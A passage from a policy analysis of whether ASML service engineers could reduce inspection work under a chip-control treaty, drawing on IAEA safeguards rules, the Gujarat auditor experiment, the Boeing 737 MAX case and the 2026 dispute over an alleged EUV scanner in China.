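Enrolling fewer engineers would be cheaper, but it would lower e, because an engineer outside the scheme who noticed something would have nowhere to report it. Training 1,000 people would also be a large undertaking for a small inspectorate. In 2024 the IAEA trained just over 300 experts from national and regional authorities in 22 events, and its introductory course for new inspectors had 11 participants.

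Mistaken reports add to inspectors' work. A slide deck from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) cites an IAEA glossary that sets the false alarm rate at 5%. As an illustration, if engineers wrongly reported 5% of compliant machines in each round, inspectors would get about 130 false alarms a year. Making a special trip of two inspector-days for each one would take 260 inspector-days, more than the 173 that the engineers save at c = 0.5. Inspectors could deal with some of these alarms on scheduled visits, but their response would be slower.

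In this model, the entire inspection programme would cost far less per year than one new EUV scanner. States negotiating over such machines could afford to inspect them, so it would make little sense to accept a lower chance of detection to save a few million euros.

Inspectorates do run short of money, however. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general warned in June that the agency could not meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. The United States and China together owe 45% of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. A chip treaty would probably depend on the same two countries. An inspectorate short of money might use engineers because it had no other way to cover the machines, which is a better reason than the savings in the table.

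### Fewer visits or better-aimed visits

The savings described so far assume that engineers' reports replace some inspections, so inspectors make fewer visits. If the reports only supplement inspections, they help inspectors target their visits better, and an engineer's silence does not count as evidence.

An inspectorate that can check only 30% of machines in each round, or 195 of the 650, has a 30% chance of catching one violating machine if it chooses at random. It could instead set aside 33 of those checks to follow up mistaken reports during its normal visits, assuming the same 5% rate of mistakes as before. It could then still check 25% of machines at random, and it would also inspect any machine that an engineer truthfully reports.

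| c | Chance of detection with the same number of checks |
| --- | --- |
| No engineers | 30% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 79% |

At c = 0.5, detection rises from 30% to 55%. Reaching 55% with random checks alone would take another 650 inspector-days a year, almost four times what the same engineers saved when the inspectorate used them to cut visits. Much of the difference comes from the low starting point, because reports add more when inspectors would otherwise have skipped 70% of the machines. An inspectorate that already covered 90% of the machines would gain only a few percentage points.

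Using reports to aim visits better also loses less than using them to cut coverage if engineers don't report. If every engineer stays silent, this inspectorate loses five percentage points to wasted follow-ups, while one that had cut its coverage from 90% to 64% because it assumed a c of 0.9 would lose 26. An operator could still try to waste inspectors' time by encouraging engineers to report trivial problems, so it would make sense to cap the number of checks set aside for reports.

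Some of the most useful information is routine, such as service dates and upgrades. If inspectors know when a scanner is due for planned maintenance, they can arrive while it is already open and look for missing or altered modules without stopping production. If they know that ASML has just upgraded a machine, they can check whether the state has updated its declaration. An engineer risks much less by passing on a service date than by reporting a crime, so this kind of information should be easier to get. But the operator also knows the maintenance schedule and would be ready for inspectors who came only on those days.

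Nuclear inspectors have found savings mostly in how they organise their own work. Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation*, list several examples but found no evidence that anyone had documented the savings systematically. Operators helped in some cases. One arranged the work at three facilities so that a single team could inspect them all. At light water reactors, the IAEA saved several hundred inspection days by ending routine quarterly visits, but only in states where it had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

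The most relevant example for chip fabs may be the IAEA's regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo. Cooley and colleagues report that basing inspectors there doubled the number of inspection days they could do and cut travel costs. The 2,340 inspector-days in this model would require about 47 inspectors working 50 field days each. If offices near the main clusters of fabs had the same effect, about 23 inspectors would be enough. Engineers who reported truthfully 90% of the time would save only about 13 inspectors.

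## What does the IAEA let operators do, and what must it do itself?

The IAEA lets plant operators measure their own nuclear material, keep the accounts, take samples, and sometimes attach or remove the IAEA's seals. It then checks enough of this work itself to reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on the operators' honesty. A chip inspectorate following this precedent could use service engineers' labour fairly freely, but it could not count their reports as inspections.

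### What the model agreement requires

Most of the rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. It is the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each of these states must run a national system to account for its nuclear material. Operators supply the measurements and records, and the state reports to the IAEA.

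Under paragraph 7, the IAEA must make "independent measurements and observations" to verify the findings of the state's system. Under paragraph 31, it must also make full use of that system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Inspectors can meet both duties by sampling at random.

Suppose an operator declares 300 containers, and anyone who wanted enough material for a bomb would have to take some from at least ten of them. A standard approximation tells inspectors how many containers to measure:

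n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, d is the number that someone has tampered with, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and n, the number of containers the inspectors measure, is 62. They rely on the operator's figures for the other 238. This avoids about four-fifths of the measuring without requiring them to trust the operator, who can't know in advance which containers they will pick.

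Scanners are a less favourable case. If one violating machine is enough to matter, d is 1 and the formula gives a sample of 585 of the 650 machines, the same figure as in the earlier model. If the treaty's members worried only about violations involving ten or more machines, inspectors would need to check only 134, which would save far more work than even perfectly honest engineers would.

Under paragraphs 74 and 75, inspectors at a plant may examine records, measure the material themselves, test the calibration of instruments, and use cameras and seals. They may also observe how the operator's staff take and analyse samples, and may take away duplicate samples. The IAEA can also arrange for the operator's laboratory to analyse a standard sample whose composition the IAEA knows. Inspectors can use any error in that analysis to judge how far to trust the laboratory's other results.

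Under paragraph 87, IAEA inspectors may not run any part of a plant or direct its staff, so they have to ask the operator to do what they need. The IAEA pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. The agreement also caps routine inspections, at a sixth of a man-year (50 inspector-days) per year for a reactor. With so little time, the IAEA could hardly avoid using the operators' work.

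Paragraph 81 lists the criteria the IAEA uses to set the number and intensity of inspections within those caps. One is how effective the state's accounting system is, including how far the plant operators are "functionally independent" of it. If the same people run the plant and keep the state's accounts, the state's figures add little to the operator's. The IAEA also considers how promptly the state reports, how much material is unaccounted for, and whether the state's reports agree with the IAEA's own verification.

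A state with a good national system can therefore earn lighter inspection. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, describe this use of a state's characteristics as a long-standing practice, which the IAEA has since organised around six factors. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) calls the national system's effectiveness an important factor. But the IAEA judges that effectiveness partly from its own measurements, so it cannot stop making them altogether.

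A chip inspectorate could similarly rate vendors by how independent they are of the fab and how well their reports match the inspectorate's own findings. But a good record of reporting minor violations would be weak evidence that a vendor would report a major one organised by the state.

### When the operator's staff do the work

The clearest example of operators' staff doing an inspector's work is in a hot cell, a shielded chamber where staff handle intensely radioactive material with remote manipulators. Inspectors want to wipe surfaces inside it, because microscopic particles can show what the plant has been processing. They can't go in, and they may not work the manipulators themselves. The glossary of safeguards terms published by the IAEA (2022) describes the solution:

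1. The IAEA assembles a sampling kit in a clean room. It contains cellulose swipes on plastic holders that the manipulators can grip.
2. The operator's staff wipe the surfaces and package the swipes under the inspector's direction. (Given paragraph 87, this presumably means that the inspector asks and the operator agrees.)
3. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria measures the radioactivity of each sample. Analysts can then extract single particles, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and identify the uranium or plutonium in them.

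The operator's staff do all the physical work in the cell, but the IAEA supplies the swipes, has an inspector present while the staff use them, and controls the analysis. The operator could clean the cell beforehand, though it would have trouble removing every particle. If the operator took its own swipes and mailed them to Austria, the results would show only what it had chosen to send.

A vendor's engineer who opened a scanner while a treaty inspector watched would be much like the hot-cell staff, but one who serviced the scanner alone and later reported that nothing was wrong would be closer to the operator who mails in its own swipe samples.

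Seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector last checked it, are a harder case because the IAEA uses so many of them. It verified more than 17,000 of the simpler, non-electronic kind in 2021, according to Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals*. Letting operators handle some seals would save inspectors many trips.

The IAEA lets operators either apply a seal or remove it, but not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The rule presumably ensures that an inspector is there when the seal is either applied or removed. If an inspector attaches the seal and the operator removes it, the IAEA can examine the removed seal for damage or substitution. If the operator attaches it, an inspector can check it on the container later. An operator who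 did both could open the container, reseal it, and hand over an undamaged seal.

Engineers have looked for ways round the limit for decades. *Application or Removal of Safeguards Seals by Facility Operators* (Mangan, Drayer and colleagues, 1990) suggested that an inspector might not have to meet a shipment between two plants if an electronic seal recorded the date and time of its removal. The IAEA could then compare that record with the shipment's arrival.

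The Sandia work concerns Sweden's planned underground repository for spent nuclear fuel, which will receive sealed casks almost daily for decades. Under the current rule, inspectors would have to stay at one end of the route continuously. Sandia wanted a seal that an operator could apply, verify and remove with the IAEA's approval. Mistakes would be hard to correct because nobody can re-verify the fuel once it is underground.

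### Why the IAEA shares instruments

Modern nuclear plants are highly automated, so inspectors need expensive instruments built into the production line, where the operator often has similar ones already. Joint-use equipment lets both sides use the same instrument. In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), Tolk of Sandia and Zendel of the IAEA call sharing the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals for efficiency and effectiveness at such plants.

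Sharing instruments can save the IAEA part of the cost of buying and maintaining them, and can provide data that a separate instrument could not easily collect. Operators have less equipment to accommodate, and inspectors and technicians may receive less radiation.

The IAEA worries most that sharing instruments with operators could cast doubt on the independence of its conclusions. An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs can look for ways to fool it. An operator who sees the readings also learns when the instrument has failed, and may be able to exploit the gap in monitoring. Tolk and Zendel warn that protecting against these risks can cost more than sharing saves.

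Even honest measurement errors can help an operator cheat. The IAEA glossary lists an expected uncertainty of about 1% in balancing the accounts of a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium, that is 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. If a shared instrument reads slightly low on a batch, an operator who sees the reading before declaring the batch can declare the lower figure and leave the difference out of its accounts. Tolk and Zendel therefore advise against sharing data until the operator has made its declaration.

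### What the IAEA demands in return

Before the IAEA shares an instrument, it needs a joint-use arrangement, a set of documents that covers how each side will use the equipment and how the IAEA will keep its conclusions independent. The deputy director general who heads its safeguards department must approve every arrangement.

All IAEA equipment undergoes a security review. For a shared instrument, the IAEA also requires a vulnerability analysis that covers how the two sides will use it. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes this analysis as an independent assessment. The analysts assume an adversary with a country's resources, who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. The adversary can practise on a copy of the instrument and make perfect counterfeits of any casing they damage.

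Authentication has to cover both the equipment and its data. Sensors and cables must sit inside enclosures that show any tampering. A cryptographic check confirms that a reading came from the right sensor at the right time and hasn't been changed since. The system must apply this check before an adversary could reach the data. According to Tolk and Zendel, adding these features to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible, so the hundreds of scanners already in fabs may be hard to retrofit.

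Authentication cannot detect shielding that an operator puts between the sensor and the material, because the sensor's reading is still genuine. Inspectors also need cameras, seals or visits to know what the sensor was measuring.

The partner in a joint-use arrangement can't touch the sealed equipment unless someone from the IAEA is present, even if the equipment breaks down. The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. If the same rules applied to scanners, the vendor's engineers couldn't do routine work on any sensor that the inspectorate relied on.

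Partners often resent these rules and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would often let partners alter the equipment or the data. Only the IAEA's director general could grant it, and until then the IAEA must treat the partner as a potential adversary. They add that without proper authentication, the IAEA can't know whether anyone has ever tampered with its data.

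The IAEA can still use data that fall short of these standards. It may check whether readings from an operator's own, untrusted equipment are consistent with its other evidence. It can rely on such data more heavily if it can confirm in another way that they are genuine. Service engineers' reports would probably belong in this category, and inspectors could check them against other evidence and follow up on any discrepancies.

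Finch and colleagues' best candidate for easy data sharing is the plant that will pack Sweden's spent fuel for burial. Its cranes and transporters could record the weight and movement of each load, and inspectors could use these data to follow the fuel through the plant. The operator is unlikely to regard the data as secret. A device from Sandia could send the inspectorate a secure copy. It connects to the operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible and does not interfere with the plant. Sandia has tested it at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in the United Kingdom. A chipmaker would probably be more protective of data from its scanners than the Swedish operator would be of data from its cranes.

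### Working with other inspectorates

The IAEA also works with two regional bodies that have their own inspectors. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded in 1957, has the same members as the European Union. The European Commission does Euratom's safeguards work, including accounting for the nuclear material in member states. Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

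Without coordination, the IAEA and Euratom would do many of the same checks at the same plants. In 1992 they agreed on the New Partnership Approach for the Euratom states without nuclear weapons. They would use common equipment, schedule inspections together, and divide inspection work and share data under special arrangements. For example, if each agency sent one inspector instead of two to a plant for five days, the total would fall from 20 inspector-days to 10.

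The actual saving is harder to establish. The IAEA glossary gives economy as the partnership's purpose but doesn't quantify the saving, and Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues found no systematic record of such savings.

The IAEA's partnership with Euratom was meant to leave the IAEA able to verify independently, and Euratom's findings do not automatically become the IAEA's. The rules on shared instruments apply to regional authorities as well as operators, so the IAEA also needs a joint-use arrangement with Euratom. ABACC is in a similar position. A four-party agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, in force since 1994, provides for the two inspectorates to cooperate, but both still have a role.

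This balance did not change when the IAEA later moved towards planning safeguards for each state as a whole. It committed to consulting state and regional authorities, particularly about work in the field, but gave neither side new rights or obligations (IAEA, 2014).

The IAEA needs these protections even with a public inspectorate whose members have treaty obligations, so a chip inspectorate should require at least the same protections when it works with a company. The European arrangement may be a better model for cooperation between national inspectors and a central body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China run checks alongside a central technical body. If they did, the three could schedule visits together and share instruments, which might save more work than using service engineers would.

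### How a vendor differs from an operator

The vendor is in some ways a better source than a nuclear operator. An operator that diverts material is reporting on its own crime, or on one that its government ordered. A vendor has no direct use for undeclared wafers, and a foreign vendor's headquarters, at least, doesn't answer to the government that the inspectorate suspects. The vendor would probably score well on the independence criterion in paragraph 81.

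But a nuclear operator has obligations that a vendor lacks. The state must ensure that its operators keep proper records, and it must send the IAEA a special report without delay if an unusual incident suggests that material may be missing. The IAEA can treat it as an anomaly if an operator ignores agreed measurement standards or someone tampers with the agency's equipment. If a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection. If the IAEA cannot verify that no material is missing, its board can take the matter further.

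| | Nuclear operator | Euratom or ABACC | Scanner vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report | Yes, through its state | Yes, under its agreements | None, unless the treaty creates one |
| Main source of money | Its own business | Public funds | Chipmakers, including the inspected fab |
| Gain from a violation | Possibly large | None that is obvious | Indirect, through more sales and service |
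| Knowledge | The whole plant | What its inspectors check | The scanners, but little about the chips |
| If it stays silent | The IAEA can demand an explanation from the state | The IAEA still has its own checks | Possibly nothing happens |

The last row matters most for replacing visits. A missing report from a nuclear operator gives inspectors a reason to act, whereas nobody would owe the inspectorate an explanation if a service engineer sent no report. A chip treaty could close part of this gap by requiring each vendor's home state to make the company report at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing unusual to report. The vendor would still depend on the fab for its income.

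The engineers' legal status would also need settling. Under the IAEA model agreement, the state receives the name and nationality of each proposed inspector and has 30 days to say whether it accepts that person. Once accepted, inspectors have legal privileges and immunities. Service engineers would lack this protection when they reported something unwelcome unless a treaty made them inspectors, in which case the fab's government could reject the ones it distrusted.

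Paragraph 88 suggests a simpler arrangement, because it requires the state to help inspectors obtain services and equipment available there. An inspectorate could similarly hire and pay a vendor's engineer to open a scanner during an inspection. The engineer would need no special status, and the inspector would be there to see what the engineer found.

### Is a centrifuge supplier a closer parallel?

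A uranium enrichment plant is a closer technical match for ASML and its customers than an ordinary nuclear plant is, because its operator may run centrifuges whose inner workings it isn't allowed to study. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) makes the centrifuges that Urenco and France's Orano use, and Russia has supplied centrifuge plants to China. These suppliers guard their designs closely.

ETC and ASML are less alike commercially, and the difference makes ASML the more independent source of information about its customers. ETC is a joint venture of Urenco and Orano, so its customers own it. ASML is a separate company that sells to many competing chipmakers, and losing one of them would hurt it less than losing Urenco would hurt ETC.

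The centrifuge case offers little guidance on how safeguards should treat a supplier's staff. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement, has no separate category for them. Its obligations fall on the state, and a visiting technician is, for most purposes, one more person working at the plant. The IAEA doesn't count the technician's visit as an inspection, and the agreement doesn't require the technician to report to the IAEA.

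A supplier could still volunteer what it knew. The IAEA uses the term "third-party information" for material that states, organisations or individuals voluntarily provide about another state, such as a government's record of exports it refused to allow. The IAEA weighs this information along with everything else it knows about a country, and can use it to decide what to look into.

The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, gives suppliers no role, but that is only weak evidence against giving them one in a chip treaty. The agreement dates from 1971, when commercial centrifuge enrichment was just beginning, and the question may never have come up. Suppliers also had their own reasons to keep everyone, including inspectors, away from their designs. But a chip treaty that accepted a vendor's reports in place of inspections would go beyond anything in the model agreement.

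## Can a vendor be trusted to report on its own customers?

The savings from using service engineers depend mostly on c, the chance that an engineer who notices a violation reports it truthfully. Nobody seems to have measured c for people who service scanners. The closest experiment, with pollution auditors in India, suggests that c could be near 0.1 when inspectors depend on the firms they inspect, and above 0.8 when they don't. For ASML, c probably varies with the type of violation. The company has good reasons to report a customer that copies its machines, but few to report one that runs them for longer than declared.

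### What the company could gain or lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML's total sales in the second quarter were €9.3 billion (*Q2 2026 financial results*, 2026). A fifth of that is about €1.9 billion, or about €20 million a day, so ASML takes in more from China in two days than the inspection programme in the earlier model would cost in a year. An inspectorate could not afford a fee large enough to make up for losing that market.

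ASML's dependence on sales to China can change quickly. China's share of its system sales fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), an analysis by the Indian policy institute Takshashila. An inspectorate might therefore have to revise its judgment of ASML's independence from one year to the next.

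ASML would not lose the whole Chinese market over one report about one fab, but other customers would hear about it, and the Chinese government might retaliate. China recently gave itself powers to penalise foreign companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. Reporting under a treaty that China had signed would be legally different, but a government that was secretly breaking the treaty might retaliate anyway.

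A customer's threat to leave is only credible if it can buy from another vendor. Chipmakers that need EUV scanners can buy them only from ASML, so they have little leverage over it. Chinese buyers of immersion scanners can already buy from Nikon, and may one day be able to rely on domestic machines. JPMorgan analysts, in a story carried by Euronext, expect those domestic machines to do limited damage to ASML even in the medium term, but see a growing long-term risk to its sales in China. ASML may therefore be most reluctant to report on its Chinese customers, whose fabs are the ones an inspectorate would most want its help with.

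ASML also doesn't see judging its customers as its job. In a written reply to the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur*, ASML (2025) argued that a supplier cannot tell whether a Chinese chipmaker should be under export controls, and that national security is a matter for governments. This seems a fair position for a company to take. ASML could hold it and still report facts, such as a scanner's location, but not decide which facts are suspicious.

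The conflict of interest is worse if ASML has broken a rule itself. Suppose a treaty required states to declare every upgrade, and ASML's sales staff sold one to a fab knowing it would hide the upgrade. ASML would expose its own part in the violation by reporting the fab.

Some incentives push the other way:

- **Legal liability.** ASML told *Nieuwsuur* that breaking export rules has serious consequences. A treaty duty to report could make silence costly too.
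- **Reputation.** ASML's shares fell by as much as 2.7% on the day that Hawkins and Leonard, in *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*, reported American suspicions about one of its EUV machines. That was roughly $14 billion at the company's May valuation, although share prices move for many reasons.
- **Protecting its technology.** A US court ruled in 2018 that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen the company's secrets, as DutchNews recalls in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). ASML has every reason to watch for customers who might help the next one.

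ASML is also alleged to have once offered to inform the US government about its Chinese customers. If true, this suggests that political pressure can outweigh commercial caution.

These incentives favour reporting some violations much more than others. The table is a guess based on ASML's commercial interest alone.

| What the operator does | Effect on ASML | Willingness to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
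| Takes a scanner apart to copy it | Helps a future competitor | High |
| Fits parts from other suppliers | Loses sales of parts and upgrades | High |
| Moves a scanner without ASML's help | Loses a relocation fee, and perhaps track of the machine | Fairly high |
| Runs a scanner for longer than declared | Sells more parts and service | Low |
| Hides an upgrade that ASML sold | Keeps the sale, and may share the blame | Very low |

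The bottom two violations let a declared fab use ASML's own equipment to make more chips than it reports. They would matter a great deal under a treaty that caps production.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on inspectors who depend on the firms they inspect comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

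Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on this system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them to keep the old arrangement. For the rest, they made four changes:

1. The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
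3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The changes made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

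Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them. An inspectorate therefore can't rely on hiring honest people without also changing their incentives.

These numbers give a rough value for c. If every plant that the old auditors reported really was over the limit, they reported 7 of every 59 violations, or 12%. Removing 80% of the false reports would raise this to about 82%. Under the earlier model's main assumptions, this increase would raise the saving in inspectors' work from about 1% to about 21%.

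The conversion is crude because the 80% figure covers several pollutants and some auditors may never have taken the measurements, so the 12% reflects failures to check as well as failures to report. The experiment also doesn't show which of the four changes had the largest effect. This matters for scanners because an inspectorate might be able to pay engineers centrally, but it could not assign them from competing companies, since only ASML can service an EUV machine.

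Scanner engineers also differ from Gujarat's auditors in some encouraging ways. A polluting plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, but a chipmaker can't shop around for a lenient EUV vendor because ASML is the only one. So c might start well above 0.12, at least for EUV.

The Gujarat trial is less encouraging about violations by a state. The plants breaking the rules there were private, and the regulator was willing to find out. The trial did not test auditors who report on their own government.

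Back-checks would also work less well for scanners than for plant emissions. A plant that emits too much soot on Monday probably still does a week later, so a second engineer can measure it again. Someone could also re-read a scanner's serial number or inspect its parts a week later, but undeclared wafers may have left the building by then. An inspectorate could therefore use back-checks to test whether engineers report a scanner's condition honestly, but it would learn less about whether they report its use honestly.

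A related experiment by the same researchers supports using engineers' reports to target inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the rate of inspection at some Gujarat plants, with the extra visits required to be random, and compliance improved only slightly. They estimated that visits the regulator chose using what it already knew about the plants cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The estimate relies partly on a model of the regulator's behaviour, so the ratio is less certain than the audit results.

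### What the engineer could gain or lose

An engineer's incentives can differ from ASML's. ASML might decide to cooperate fully while an engineer in a particular fab keeps quiet, or an engineer might want to report something that ASML would prefer to keep private.

Service engineers gain little from a sale of scanners, but they depend on ASML for pay and promotion. They also depend on the customer's staff in small ways every day, and a team that resents an engineer can make the job miserable, for instance by delaying access to the machines. The customer could also ask ASML to replace the engineer. An engineer who reported a violation would have to keep working beside people who may have guessed who reported it.

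An engineer who lives in the inspected state could be prosecuted for reporting, which is a more serious risk than ASML's risk of losing a customer. China's broadly worded counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. A treaty could make certain reports legal, but the engineer could still be prosecuted if the authorities decided that a report went beyond what the treaty allowed.

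The benefits of reporting are smaller and less certain. An engineer might act from conscience, or to avoid blame if the violation came out later. Some engineers will have friends among the customer's staff, which would make reporting harder still.

ASML's internal rules also limit what its engineers in China could recognise. Its chief executive told TechCrunch in a May 2026 interview (*ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*) that the company has completely separated staff who can use EUV technology, documents and training from those who can't. Its team in China is among those who can't. This protects ASML's secrets, but an engineer who has never worked on an EUV machine may not recognise a part of one.

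A report may also not make it all the way up the company. If an engineer, a team leader and a country manager each have an 80% chance of passing on an awkward finding, the inspectorate will hear about only 51% of what engineers notice. Several engineers usually know the same machine, which helps if they can all report directly to the inspectorate. If five engineers each have a 20% chance of reporting a problem, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. But this assumes that they decide independently, and people with the same employer and the same fears probably don't.

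The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about letting a company's employees act for its regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. Boeing still paid and supervised the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered software (MCAS) that pushed the nose down.

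The US House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

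Unlike ASML's engineers, these Boeing employees had a formal duty to the regulator, but they were checking their own employer's product. An ASML engineer would usually be reporting on another company's conduct, so the Boeing case is closest to a situation in which ASML itself has something to hide. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees whom companies choose for this work and prohibiting companies from interfering with them. It left the practice in place, and the FAA could hardly manage without it.

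### Did an EUV machine reach China?

On 19 June 2026, Hawkins and Leonard reported for Bloomberg that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had met ASML's leaders several times and raised his suspicion that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. That would break export restrictions that date from 2019.

ASML had been working on its answer for some time. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, it began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". The document made three main claims:

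- ASML's count showed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in China.
- ASML could automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or loss of connection in its EUV machines.
- Customers could not remove, transport or relocate an EUV machine without ASML's involvement.

According to The Economist, ASML also told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 machines and that its own engineers handled the components it shipped to customers' fabs. Fouquet had already said in the TechCrunch interview that every EUV machine was either with a customer or had been dismantled and returned to ASML.

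The US government published no evidence. Several senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence of a different offence, that ASML had shipped to China components that could go into EUV machines and special equipment for transporting the machines. They said the proof was too sensitive to share, and declined to say whether they had seen evidence of an EUV machine in China or why the government hadn't acted on the evidence it had. The Commerce Department didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

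The officials also complained about ASML's rush to ship immersion scanners to China before new controls took effect, though the shipments were legal. They alleged that the company was helping SwaySure, a Chinese partner of Huawei, to withstand American rules. Hawkins and Leonard point out that those rules still allow some business with SwaySure, and that Washington could stop ASML from working with it but hasn't.

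ASML denied the allegations. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that the company said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The denial is broad, but it doesn't obviously cover parts that fit both EUV and older machines, or a frame for transporting a scanner, which isn't used in the machine. It also covers only what ASML itself shipped.

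### What ASML's records could settle

ASML accounted for every EUV machine it had ever made and concluded that none was missing. It did not search China for one, and its staff there aren't trained on EUV machines. Its argument is strong if the list is complete and every entry is correct.

Outsiders could check most of it fairly cheaply. Inspecting all 314 working machines, at one inspector-day each, would cost about €3.5 million at the IAEA's average rate. There seems to be no public record of anyone doing this. The customers are in countries friendly to the United States, so inspecting them would have been easier than most inspections a treaty would need.

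The 26 retired machines are harder to check. They no longer send data, and if they went back to ASML in pieces, as Fouquet said, most of the evidence about them is in ASML's own warehouses and files. An EUV machine has about 100,000 components, so even an accurate list of machines could miss a few stray parts.

ASML's records are least useful for checking the officials' more specific claim, about parts and transport equipment. Many industry experts consider it highly unlikely that a whole ASML machine went to China, according to The Economist, but some think related components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML might have no record of such a sale. The count also leaves out the Shenzhen prototype, because ASML didn't build it.

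The Dutch government could have given an independent view, since its customs service has the power to investigate ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to defend Dutch export controls. On 2 July he told The Economist that his government wasn't investigating the allegation at that time. A briefing note from the next day, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), describes the Bloomberg article as passing on rumours.

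Sjoerdsma gave parliament his formal answers on 10 July, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026). He said there was currently no reason for enforcement action and agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls. But he wouldn't say whether the United States had shared any evidence, and he declined to assess ASML's statements in public. So the government best placed to confirm ASML's account did not publicly do so.

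Neither side seems to have published further evidence since then. People briefed on the American claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which leaves unclear how strong the evidence is. DutchNews reports that the United States had previously voiced suspicions about EUV machines in China, also without producing evidence.

The dispute is now over the MATCH Act, which would end ASML's sales of immersion scanners to China and its servicing there. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill from passing (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). A week later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it extremely reckless. It could become law this month as part of the annual defence bill, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de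 nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

ASML is probably right that China doesn't have one of its EUV machines. Moving or running one without ASML's staff would be very hard, and the US government has had months to produce evidence of one in China. The claim about parts is harder to judge, because neither the officials' evidence nor ASML's shipping records are public. ASML's records made a missing machine look unlikely, but they didn't settle the dispute, because the US government had no way of knowing the records were complete, or at least didn't say it had checked.

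### Why bad news from a vendor is more credible

ASML's denial is weak evidence, even if it is true, because a company that had lost track of an EUV machine might well have issued the same denial. If ASML had instead told Washington that a machine was missing from a customer's fab, hardly anyone would have doubted it, because the admission would have hurt both ASML and an important customer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea of the size of this difference:

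odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if there is a violation / chance of it if there isn't)

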